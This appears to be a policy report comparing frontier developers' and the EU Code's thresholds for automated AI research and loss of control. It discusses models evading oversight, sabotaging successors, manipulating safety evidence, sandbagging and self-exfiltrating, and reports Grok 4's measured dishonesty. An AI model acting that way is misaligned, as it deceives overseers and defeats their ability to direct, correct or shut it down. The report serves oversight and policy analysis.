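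Benchmark scores also can show faster progress only after the research behind it is over. This is the main argument for letting Anthropic act on expectations. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a company waiting for benchmarks to confirm a faster trend could make its safety decision after the work that the decision was supposed to govern.

It is also difficult to decide what to protect. Google expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's working methods, so a thief who stole only the model's weights would get less of the benefit. This is one reason Google recommends a lower security level for acceleration than for automation.

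OpenAI has since proposed a different measure for thresholds that the whole industry could share. *People must remain in control of the future* suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. Such a threshold would avoid the argument about how much of a speed-up is due to AI, but it would show little about whether a model could do a research team's job.

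### What Anthropic and METR have found

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for acceleration, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones.

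The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document on a model's abilities and risks that accompanies its release) that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. It also said the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. The two statements are compatible, because the doubling test can apply to a company's expected progress even if no single existing model meets it. But this makes the result awkward to use in a system usually described as sorting models by ability.

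Anthropic's earlier assessments show how quickly its view changed. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in May and found its conclusion about automated research poorly supported. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

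Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covered models up to 15 July, reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

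Anthropic's own estimates then rose. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of at least 1.5 times the earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7 times.

METR carried out the most thorough outside study between 12 August and 29 October. It examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers were very uncertain and thought the true figure could be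 anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

They also measured progress on the version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic uses, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the ends of that interval applied to the 9-fold baseline in Anthropic's illustration, the results would be 27-fold and about 470-fold a year. This is only a guide, because the index measures test scores and not effective scale-up, but it shows how much difference the uncertainty makes.

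*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other laboratories. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either problem could make the recent acceleration look larger than it is.

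METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. At a rate of 1.9, AI would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, and other causes would have added the rest. Anthropic's test requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. On these figures, the doubtful part of the test is whether the rate has doubled.

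Staff estimates were far higher. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The clarification in version 3.1 was still important, because Anthropic would have crossed the threshold long before if it had measured researchers' productivity and believed its staff.

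Anthropic also has an R&D Automation Index, which tracks who does the work. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz mentions its best-known result, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. That figure is for August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The index is useful evidence of a trend, but 26% is far from replacing the whole staff, and the index doesn't measure how much faster research has become.

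If all three companies' thresholds had applied to Anthropic in October, METR's central estimate would probably have put the company above Google's acceleration level, roughly at Anthropic's own doubling test, and well short of OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report, said the doubling test appeared to have been met already. Her view is reasonable, though the numbers are not conclusive.

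Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that it had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That danger is real, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about the present and Anthropic's forecasts about the future. The redacted material includes forecasts for future models, which are the evidence needed for a decision based on expectations.

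### What OpenAI has claimed

OpenAI's public evidence is more limited. In September 2026 it said it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI judged this by its own metrics. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which could set its own research questions and would need less supervision.

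The intern resembles the assistant in OpenAI's High threshold, but the two claims are different. A count of agent-workdays measures how much work the agents do. A laboratory could use thousands of agents on duplicated or mistaken experiments and make very little progress. The High threshold concerns the effect on research, which OpenAI would have to measure against what its staff could do in 2024.

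In April 2025, OpenAI determined that its models o3 and o4-mini did not reach the High threshold for self-improvement. Those models are now too old to provide much evidence about current ones.

### Does research automation belong with loss of control?

Developers commonly say they track research automation because it speeds up every other danger. Anthropic argues that automating AI research could by itself make capabilities improve so quickly that all the other threats in its policy develop very fast. These include chemical and biological weapons, and sabotage by misaligned AI systems. Google calls research ability a "cross-cutting risk factor" for much the same reason.

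This is a strong argument for having a threshold, but a weaker one for placing it under loss of control. Faster research might bring forward a model that helps terrorists, but the terrorists would still be the ones using it. It could also bring forward better defences.

The effect on oversight is a better reason to count automated AI research as dangerous. Suppose a laboratory produces a new model once a year and its safety team needs three months to test each one. At 2.5 times the pace, a new model arrives about every 21 weeks, which still leaves time for the tests. At 5 times the pace, one arrives about every 10 weeks, before the team has finished testing the previous model. OpenAI gives this kind of reason for its Critical level, saying that progress could become so fast that its current oversight would miss new risks, including risks to human control of the AI system itself.

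The staff could also lose track of the research. Zinner quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that using Claude to accelerate its work might make some processes "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control". If AI systems write the code, run the experiments and summarise the results, people may keep formal authority over the work but have less and less basis for their decisions.

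The case against counting automated AI research as a loss of control is that people can direct it from beginning to end. METR found that human researchers at Anthropic remained in control and that most of the acceleration came from their use of AI as an assistant. The doubling test applies whether or not people direct the research, so a company could meet it with a person choosing every research question and approving every experiment. It would be strange to call this a loss of control.

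Like replication, automated AI research multiplies other harms but is not itself a harm. For example, a laboratory does not injure anyone by training a better model in half the time.

Some of the possible harms depend on the AI remaining obedient. Anthropic's threshold formally covers research in energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, and one of Anthropic's concerns is a rapid disruption of the global balance of power. A government or company could cause such a disruption with AI systems that followed its instructions.

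The objection about human direction is stronger against the acceleration thresholds than against the thresholds for replacing staff. A laboratory can become twice as fast with its researchers still involved in everything. Once a model can replace all of them, the laboratory can choose to continue without anyone who understands the work, and competition may give it a reason to do so. The model meets the replacement threshold whether or not the laboratory makes that choice.

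Anthropic seems to recognise this difference. According to UA.News, it told investors that it did not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, and that it was considering policy changes to preserve human control. Such a limit would concern people's role in the research, which neither of Anthropic's present tests measures directly.

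Keeping people in charge would also help only if they could trust what the AI systems told them. Anthropic notes that AI systems at this level might produce much of the research behind its risk assessments and also be very good at deception. It therefore recommends that developers consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence, which could happen however fast a laboratory works.

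## How do developers define the danger of a model acting against them?

An AI system that manipulated the evidence about its own safety would be working against the people responsible for it. Developers usually discuss this danger as misalignment, a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developers or users intend. Most misalignment is minor. For example, a chatbot that flatters people instead of correcting them is misaligned, but few people would call it a threat to human control. Developers therefore have to decide which signs show that misalignment has become dangerous, and they have chosen quite different ones.

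Google DeepMind asks whether a model could evade oversight. Anthropic also considers how much people rely on the model and what it can access, while xAI measures tendencies such as lying.

### How Google DeepMind's wording changed

Google introduced its first levels for this danger in February 2025, in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. An exploratory section covered "deceptive alignment", which Google defined as the risk that AI systems "purposefully undermine human control over AI systems". When it announced the change, Google DeepMind (2025) used "deliberately" instead of "purposefully". Google took no position on how likely this was. It dropped its old autonomy threshold in the same version, partly because the new section covered most of the advanced risk that threshold was meant to address.

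The section set out two levels of instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out intermediate steps that serve a goal. At Level 1, a model would understand its situation and be able to evade basic oversight well enough that Google couldn't rule out a serious loss of human control without further safeguards. Google proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. At Level 2, Google would be unable to detect or rule out the danger even with monitoring. It proposed no safeguard for this level and described the problem as future work.

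In version 3.0, published in September 2025, Google renamed the section "misalignment" and dropped the word "purposefully". The concern was now that general-purpose agents might be misaligned and "become difficult to control". Evaluators can apply this definition more easily, because they can see that an agent resists correction but can't easily establish that it does so on purpose.

In other ways the new version was more tentative. Google called the levels illustrative, left misalignment off its list of identified risk domains, and set no criteria for accepting the risk. It had described chain-of-thought monitoring as "an effective mitigation" in February, but only as "one possible mitigation" in September.

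Google made its firmer commitments under its category for machine learning research. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that models able to greatly accelerate AI research also pose misalignment risks. Such a model might act without direction, and developers would probably build it into the process that produces and deploys other models. Google therefore also conducts safety case reviews for large internal deployments.

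Flynn and colleagues also described the earlier instrumental reasoning levels as warnings of when a model "starts to think deceptively". This is misleading because the framework defines the levels by what a model is able to do, so a model could reach Level 1 without deceiving anyone.

In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google merged its misalignment and machine learning research categories. It kept Level 1 almost word for word as the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level, but dropped Level 2. In July 2026, Google DeepMind still listed version 3.1 as the latest.

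Level 2 was the only part of the framework that described when monitoring stops working. Google can still consider the strength of its defences when it assesses a model, but it no longer has a level for models its monitors can't handle.

### What the current definition means

A model reaches the tracked level if its instrumental reasoning gives it enough situational awareness and stealth that, "absent additional mitigations, we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

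Instrumental reasoning is mostly ordinary planning. An agent booking a trip abroad may work out that the traveller needs a visa, and that the visa application needs a photograph. Developers want models to have this ability because an agent is not much use without it. But an agent with the wrong goal could use the same ability to work out that its developer would correct the goal if they noticed it.

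Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting. This is broader than Shevlane and colleagues' use of the term, since it would also cover mundane facts, such as which files an agent can edit and whether anyone reads its logs. The model must be able to use these details, not just recite facts about itself.

Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight mechanisms, but Google doesn't define "basic". A fairly weak model might evade oversight at a company that looks at a log once a week but have no chance at one that reviews every action. So whether a model reaches this level depends partly on the oversight Google has in mind.

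The phrase "absent additional mitigations" means that Google must judge the model as if it had no extra safeguards. Otherwise, Google could classify a model as below the threshold because a monitor was watching it, and then use that classification to justify removing the monitor.

The words "cannot rule out" put the burden of proof on Google. A model can reach the level without any evidence that it would undermine human control, as long as Google has no convincing argument that it couldn't. This is a cautious rule, but it makes a model's status depend on the quality of Google's evidence. Google might move an unchanged model back below the level after running better tests, or wrongly conclude from poor tests that it had ruled the danger out.

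*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written by a member of GovAI's team in a personal capacity, calls the definition "notably vague". It says it is unclear which evaluations Google would use to decide whether a model has reached the level, and that this level is arguably the most important tracked level to get right. The criticism is fair, since "basic", "significantly" and "cannot rule out" all leave a lot to Google's judgement. Google has some reason not to publish its exact tests, because future models might learn to recognise them, but it could still describe what kind of result would count.

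### What tests of stealth and situational awareness have found

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to rule out severe harm from scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. They argued that a model could cause such harm only if it had both basic situational awareness and stealth at the 95th percentile of human ability.

The researchers wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness and ran them on models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. They concluded that the models did not reach the required level of either ability.

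This result is less reassuring for the 2026 threshold, because the researchers were considering severe harm, whereas the tracked level covers harm that is "significant but not severe". A model might be much less stealthy than the top 5% of people and still get past basic oversight. The models they tested are also now old.

In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* listed four established risk domains and, separately, an exploratory approach to misalignment. Google released the model under version 3.0 of the framework, which had no explicit criteria for deciding whether the misalignment risk was acceptable, though test results could inform the company's judgement.

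A developer can argue that a model is incapable of scheming only until models improve enough to pass tests of that ability. After that, the developer has to argue either that the model would not scheme or that other safeguards would stop it.

### When Google can accept the risk

Google's tracked levels are less demanding than its critical levels, which concern severe harm. For a critical level, Google requires a safety case, recommends a specific level of security, and sets an alert threshold. None of these applies to a tracked level, though Google must still judge that its security is adequate.

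At the stealth level, Google mainly adds a commitment to periodically reassess the misalignment risk that remains after safeguards. These assessments also cover high-risk uses inside the company. If Google finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it commits to adding safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring.

Evidence about a model's propensities also counts for more at the tracked level than at a critical level, where it only helps Google judge whether the safeguards are good enough. At the tracked level, it can be enough to satisfy the deployment requirement, because Google can accept the risk if it judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for a material risk of significant harm. A model that can evade basic oversight might therefore go into use without extra deployment safeguards because Google believes it wouldn't try.

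This is reasonable in principle. Companies employ accountants who would know how to embezzle, and rely partly on the accountants' honesty. But it is hard to get good enough evidence about a model.

If an agent never misbehaves in 300 independent trials, evaluators can be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehaviour is below about 1%. If a company then runs the agent 100,000 times a day, that result is still compatible with almost 1,000 incidents a day. More trials without misbehaviour would lower this figure, but they would not help if the agent could tell a trial from real use.

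Google can also look at past incidents, which are less artificial than tests. But a model that is good at stealth might cause incidents that nobody records, so the evidence about propensity is likely to be weakest for the models where Google needs it most.

The merger of the two categories also left a gap, because Google has no separate critical level for misalignment and the category's critical levels all concern AI research. Suppose a very stealthy model manages payments for a large bank but is poor at AI research. It could reach the tracked level but never a critical level in this category, however much damage it could do at the bank.

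*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* suggests that Google merged the categories because they have similar threat models and need similar safeguards. Merging them makes sense for models that work inside an AI company, but less sense for the model at the bank.

### Anthropic's threshold for models in sensitive jobs

Anthropic's policy in early February 2026 required the company to make a case about misalignment once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic had already practised making such a case in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report examined the models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned autonomous actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

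Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published later in February, gave misalignment its own threshold.

In the current version, Anthropic calls the threshold "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals on their own. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe through sabotage.

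Reliance and access depend on how people use a model, so a company could bring a model over the threshold by giving it more access, without further training. Requiring only "moderate" ability makes sense because a model that is moderately good at sabotage may be more dangerous with access to critical systems than a highly skilled one without it.

Despite the threshold's name, a model could meet it without being misaligned if it had the right job and enough ability. Anthropic asks what the systems could do "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently".

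The harm may also come long after the sabotage. In the near term, Anthropic is most concerned about systems that major AI companies use extensively in their own work. These systems might be able to influence how their successors are trained or change the evidence about whether those successors are safe. For example, a model might introduce a subtle flaw into its successor that nobody discovers until the successor is running important services. Anthropic expects the threshold may later apply to systems in government and other high-stakes settings.

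Once the threshold is met, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage" of this kind. At first, the argument may be fairly simple and rely on the limits of what the models can do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to combine several kinds of evidence:

- Restrictions on what models can access, along with reviews of the code they write
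- Assessments showing that the models are incapable of irreversible sabotage
- Monitoring or restriction of how the company uses the models
- Evidence that the models have no propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users

Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed, presumably because people can usually repair damage they find in time. The ability to hide is therefore central to its threshold, as it is to Google's.

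In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave reasons to expect good behaviour before considering test results. It drew these reasons from its experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and the difficulty of producing research models that are coherently or subtly misaligned. It then turned to its alignment assessment and argued that its models had no dangerous coherent misaligned goals and only limited misalignment in particular contexts.

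The first part of this argument, experience with earlier models, is useful because a model can't easily distort it by behaving well during a test, but it is a poor guide if developers change how they train new models. The two kinds of evidence are therefore more convincing together than alone.

As with automated research, Anthropic commits itself to less than it recommends for the industry. According to GovAI, Anthropic will publish details of its models' capabilities and its monitoring practices at this threshold, regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic's policy also includes details of the models' propensities and the overall level of risk. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation for the industry continually, but does not guarantee this because AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

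A company can also respond to a threshold in ways its policy does not describe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to change or avoid a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to take precautions with an obviously risky model even if it stays below the threshold. He would prefer developers to honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to matter. Outsiders can't rely on a threshold if developers can revise it whenever they find it inconvenient.

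### How xAI measures loss of control

xAI places much more emphasis on behaviour. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company names malicious use and loss of control as its two main categories of risk. It links loss of control to "concerning propensities" that could make a model harder to control, including deception, power-seeking, manipulation and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

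To test for deception, xAI used MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that check whether a model reports its beliefs honestly under pressure to lie. Evaluators record the model's answer in a situation where lying would be advantageous, then ask about the same belief in a separate situation and compare the two answers. The model counts as dishonest on a question if it has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

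Grok 4 had a dishonesty rate of 0.43, meaning it lied on about 430 of the 1,000 questions. The rate could be higher among questions where it had consistent beliefs, because the 1,000 also include questions where its beliefs were inconsistent. For example, if it had consistent beliefs on 800 questions, it would have lied on about 54% of them.

xAI also reported a sycophancy rate of 0.07. This is the average relative change in the model's accuracy when a user suggests a misleading answer. On xAI's own scale for political bias, where 0 means no bias and 1 means significant bias, the model scored 0.36. Political bias may matter a great deal to users, but it is a strange measure of whether people can direct or stop an AI system.

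xAI concluded that Grok 4 presented a low overall risk of loss of control. The dishonesty rate alone doesn't contradict this, because lying in answer to a question is very different from resisting shutdown. Some of the lies might even be attempts to follow instructions in the scenario. But for the same reasons, a much lower score would not have been good evidence that people could control the model.

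xAI's main safeguard against these propensities also has a weakness. The company adds instructions to the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before a user's request, telling the model to avoid the unwanted behaviour. It found that this sharply reduced deception. But the safeguard depends on the model following instructions, so it would be least useful against a model that had stopped following them.

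xAI recognises that capability matters too. It gives the example of a rogue AI that copies its own weights out of the company, and says that this would require the ability to manipulate people and hack systems. It tests persuasion and hacking, but places both under "dual-use capabilities", where it mainly discusses malicious users. The model card has no combined test of whether Grok 4 could escape control and would try to. The card dates from August 2025, and xAI may assess its newer models differently.

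### Where OpenAI's categories fit

OpenAI divides much of this danger between two of its research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards. A model that sandbags could hide a dangerous ability during testing, so the developer might never add the right safeguards. Even if the developer tests the model correctly, the model could still undermine its safeguards.

Because both are research categories, neither has a threshold that would trigger safeguards, but OpenAI still has to consider misalignment when a model reaches a threshold in another category.

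| Developer | What the definition or test concerns | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Google, tracked level | Situational awareness and the ability to evade basic oversight | Periodic assessments, and approval before release or high-risk internal use |
| Anthropic | Reliance, access, and moderate ability to act alone and conceal it | Published risk assessments; a recommended argument that sabotage will not occur |
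| xAI | Propensities such as deception and manipulation | Measurement, and instructions to avoid the behaviour |
| OpenAI, research categories | Hiding abilities during tests, and undermining safeguards | Further research into threats and measurements |

Suppose two companies use identical copies of a model that is good at evading basic oversight but has never lied in a test. One company has the model draft letters, which a person reads before sending. The other has it write most of the training code for the company's next model, and staff check very little of that code.

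Both copies would probably reach the tracked level under Google's definition, because they have the same abilities. Only the second company's copy would likely meet Anthropic's threshold. Both would do well on xAI's test for deception. Under OpenAI's framework, the model's skill at evading oversight would not trigger safeguards at either company unless the model also reached a threshold in a tracked category.

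## What does loss of control mean in law?

The EU Code of Practice contains a single definition of loss of control, and every company that signs its safety chapter has to assess that risk. Companies that sell advanced models in the European Union therefore have less freedom than they do in their own frameworks, where they can choose which signs of misalignment to track.

The European Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, after nine months of drafting led by independent experts. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act binds companies whether they sign or not. CSET says the main attraction of signing is a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take adherence to the Code as showing compliance with the Act. This may slightly overstate the benefit, since signatories acknowledged in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that adherence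 was not conclusive evidence of compliance. When the final version came out, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral voiced support for it, while Meta announced it would not sign.

### An outcome and a list of causes

The definition is in an appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models. The definition begins with an outcome: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

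Because of the "or", losing any one of the three abilities is enough. If people could switch a model off but could no longer change its behaviour through training, they would have lost control of it under this definition. The word "reliably" broadens the definition further. An agent that obeys a stop command 95 times out of 100 would meet it, because the command isn't reliable, though few people would describe that agent as out of control.

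The definition doesn't specify which humans. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't shut down the copies on other people's machines, but the people running those copies usually can. On a literal reading, this is not a loss of control, because somebody can still stop each copy. A stolen model would also count as under control, because the thief could stop it.

The Code also sets no minimum duration, so a loss of control lasting a few hours could qualify. The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for cases where control is very hard or impossible to regain. Under the Code, any severity requirement has to come from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

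The second sentence of the definition lists eight things from which such a risk "may emerge". They are quite different in kind, as a separate appendix shows by sorting sources of risk into capabilities, propensities, and a third group of affordances and other circumstances.

| Cause named in the definition | Closest entry in the appendix on sources | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent or values | Misalignment with intent; misalignment with values | Propensity |
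| Self-reasoning | Reasoning about itself, its environment or whether it is under evaluation | Capability |
| Self-replication | Ability to self-replicate | Capability |
| Self-improvement | Ability to self-improve | Capability |
| Deception | Ability to deceive; tendency to use abilities in harmful ways | Both |
| Resistance to goal modification | Harmful resistance to goal modification | Propensity |
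| Power-seeking behaviour | Power-seeking | Propensity |
| Autonomously creating or improving AI | Ability to automate AI research and development | Capability |

None of the eight causes is an affordance, so a reader who saw only the definition would think that loss of control comes entirely from the model. The appendix on sources does include access to tools, weak infrastructure security and the level of human oversight, any of which could determine whether people can stop a model. A provider still has to consider these when it looks for risks, and the word "may" leaves the definition open to other causes.

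The list also omits the ability to evade human oversight, which the appendix lists as a separate capability and which is close to what Google DeepMind tracks as stealth. The Code's glossary partly fills this gap by defining deception as behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others", and gives the example of a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately does badly. The definition does not require intent, so evaluators can apply it without settling what a model intends, but it might also cover a model that consistently makes the same honest mistake.

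Autonomy appears twice in the appendix, once as an ability and once as a permission. The list of capabilities includes the ability "to operate autonomously", and the list of affordances includes the level of human oversight, with "degree of model autonomy" as the example. The first draft of the Code listed autonomy only as a capability, and its entry for "human oversight" didn't mention autonomy. The second use first appeared in the next version.

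A provider can measure a model's ability to act on its own by giving it longer and longer tasks in the laboratory. But customers decide how closely to watch their agents, so the provider often can't measure how much permission the model will have to do so. The Code therefore calls for the provider to explain its assumptions about how others will use the model and how uncertain those assumptions are.

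### What a systemic risk leaves out

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies and people that use the models. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models.

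In practice, regulators start with the amount of computing used in training. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

Pan and colleagues found that some systems built on 14-billion-parameter models could copy themselves. Models this small could spread with the fewest resources, but this approach is likely to exclude them unless the Commission designates them individually. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A 14-billion-parameter model would therefore need about 120 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations, far more than developers normally used for models of that size in 2025.

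The standard set by the most advanced models also changes over time. Suppose the best model of one year can rent servers and keep copies of itself running for a month, and two years later dozens of ordinary models can do the same. Each of them is no less dangerous than the first, and the total danger is probably larger. But the ability no longer sets the most advanced models apart, so a provider could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

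The experts who led the drafting favoured a narrow scope. In their statement accompanying the final text, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to make clear that the obligations apply only to risks specific to frontier models. This would spare small companies from rules meant for the largest ones, but would also make it easier to overlook older dangers once they had become common.

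Accidents caused by excessive permissions are another doubtful case, because the risk comes more from the permissions than from any advanced ability. If a mediocre agent with an administrator's password wipes a hospital's records before anyone can stop it, people have lost control of it, but an agent from several years earlier could have done the same damage.

However, a provider whose model is already within the rules can't use such arguments to skip loss of control, which is one of four risks it must always identify, along with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Article 3(65) matters more when the provider decides which scenarios to examine, because the Code directs signatories to interpret its lists in light of that article when in doubt.

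### How the drafters folded in automated research

The EU AI Act doesn't define loss of control. The closest it comes is *Recital 110*, part of the introductory text that explains the law but doesn't impose duties. The recital lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and, later, as a separate item, the risk of models making copies of themselves. Drafting the Code meant deciding which of these risks belonged together.

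Their first draft, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks. One was "Loss of Control", which it described in an almost circular way as an inability to control "powerful autonomous" models. Another was the automated use of models for AI research and development, on the grounds that this could greatly speed up progress and lead to unpredictable developments. Automated AI research therefore began as a separate risk that did not require a loss of control.

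In December, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reduced the list to five. Loss of control became "Loss of human oversight", and automated AI research became an example within it, alongside evading oversight and a tendency to deceive. The drafters did not explain this merger, but they said they had clarified that capabilities "are not risks in themselves". This probably explains the merger, because automating research is a capability and under the new rule could be listed only as a source of some other risk.

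The drafters listed the criteria they had used to select the risks, including whether international guidance already recognised a risk and whether a provider could meaningfully assess it. They also looked for harm that could arrive quickly, spread from one system to another, or be hard to reverse. Loss of oversight meets most of these criteria well. It is less clearly something a provider can assess, because so much depends on how other people use the model.

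By the third draft, in March 2025, the old name was back and the list was down to four risks. Hugging Face objected to the selection in its comments on that draft, *EU AI Act*, and called cyber offence "by far the most concrete" of the four. It worried that the choice of risks would exclude smaller companies and researchers from the work. The objection had some merit against the earlier wording, since nobody could design a test for an "inability to control". The final wording is more concrete, because evaluators can check separately whether people can direct a model, modify it and shut it down. But evaluators still can't observe large-scale loss of control before it happens, whereas they can watch a model break into a test network.

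The merger changed which cases count as a systemic risk. In the earlier example of the laboratory working at two and a half times its normal rate, people might still direct every project. Under the first draft, the acceleration was a systemic risk whoever was in charge. Under the final Code, "autonomously creating or improving AI models" is only a possible cause of loss of control, and the laboratory's staff have not lost the ability to direct, modify or shut down anything.

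This answers the objection that it would be strange to call well-supervised research a loss of control, but it leaves the other reasons for worrying about fast research without an obvious category. The provider must look for systemic risks beyond the fixed four, and the Code's examples include risks from the concentration of power. A provider whose research is very fast might have to consider its pace as a risk of that kind, but it has more room to conclude that the risk isn't systemic than it would with one of the fixed four.

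### What a provider has to do

A company that signs the chapter must write scenarios in which people lose control of its model, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must cover the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects, as the risk requires, and include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour. Evaluators must also try to prevent the model from hiding its abilities.

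The company then compares the results with risk tiers it has defined in advance. The Code requires these tiers to be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. A company may add propensities or risk estimates, but can't rely on them alone. It may use different criteria for other systemic risks if tiers don't suit them, but not for loss of control.

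The Code therefore defines loss of control by an outcome but has companies decide whether the risk is acceptable mainly by measuring models' abilities. Tests of lying and flattery, like those in xAI's 2025 model card, would not be enough on their own to set a risk tier. Anthropic's threshold for models in high-stakes settings fits the Code better because it includes a moderate ability to act alone and conceal it, although its criteria on reliance and access would only supplement the measure of ability.

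Companies choose how much risk to accept. CSET regards defining the standard in advance as the main check on this freedom, because a company then can't quietly relax it just before a release. The company can still publish a new version of its framework, but it has to record what changed and why.

If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must deal with it before it goes on developing the model, using it internally or releasing it. Depending on the case, it may have to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, and then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

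The company must normally bring in outside evaluators, who can't depend on it financially or answer to its managers. They need suitable access, which may include the model's chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it has to take the added uncertainty into account. This exception could matter a lot for loss of control, since few organisations have experience testing for it.

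Before releasing a model, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report must describe how the model is used "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", so a company must tell the regulator if its model helps to train or check its successor. The public may see much less than the regulator does, and CSET criticises the Code for requiring companies to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

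### Five days to report an escape

Signatories also have to report serious incidents. The deadline runs from the moment a company learns that its model was involved, and depends on what happened:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights"
- Ten days for a death
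- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights

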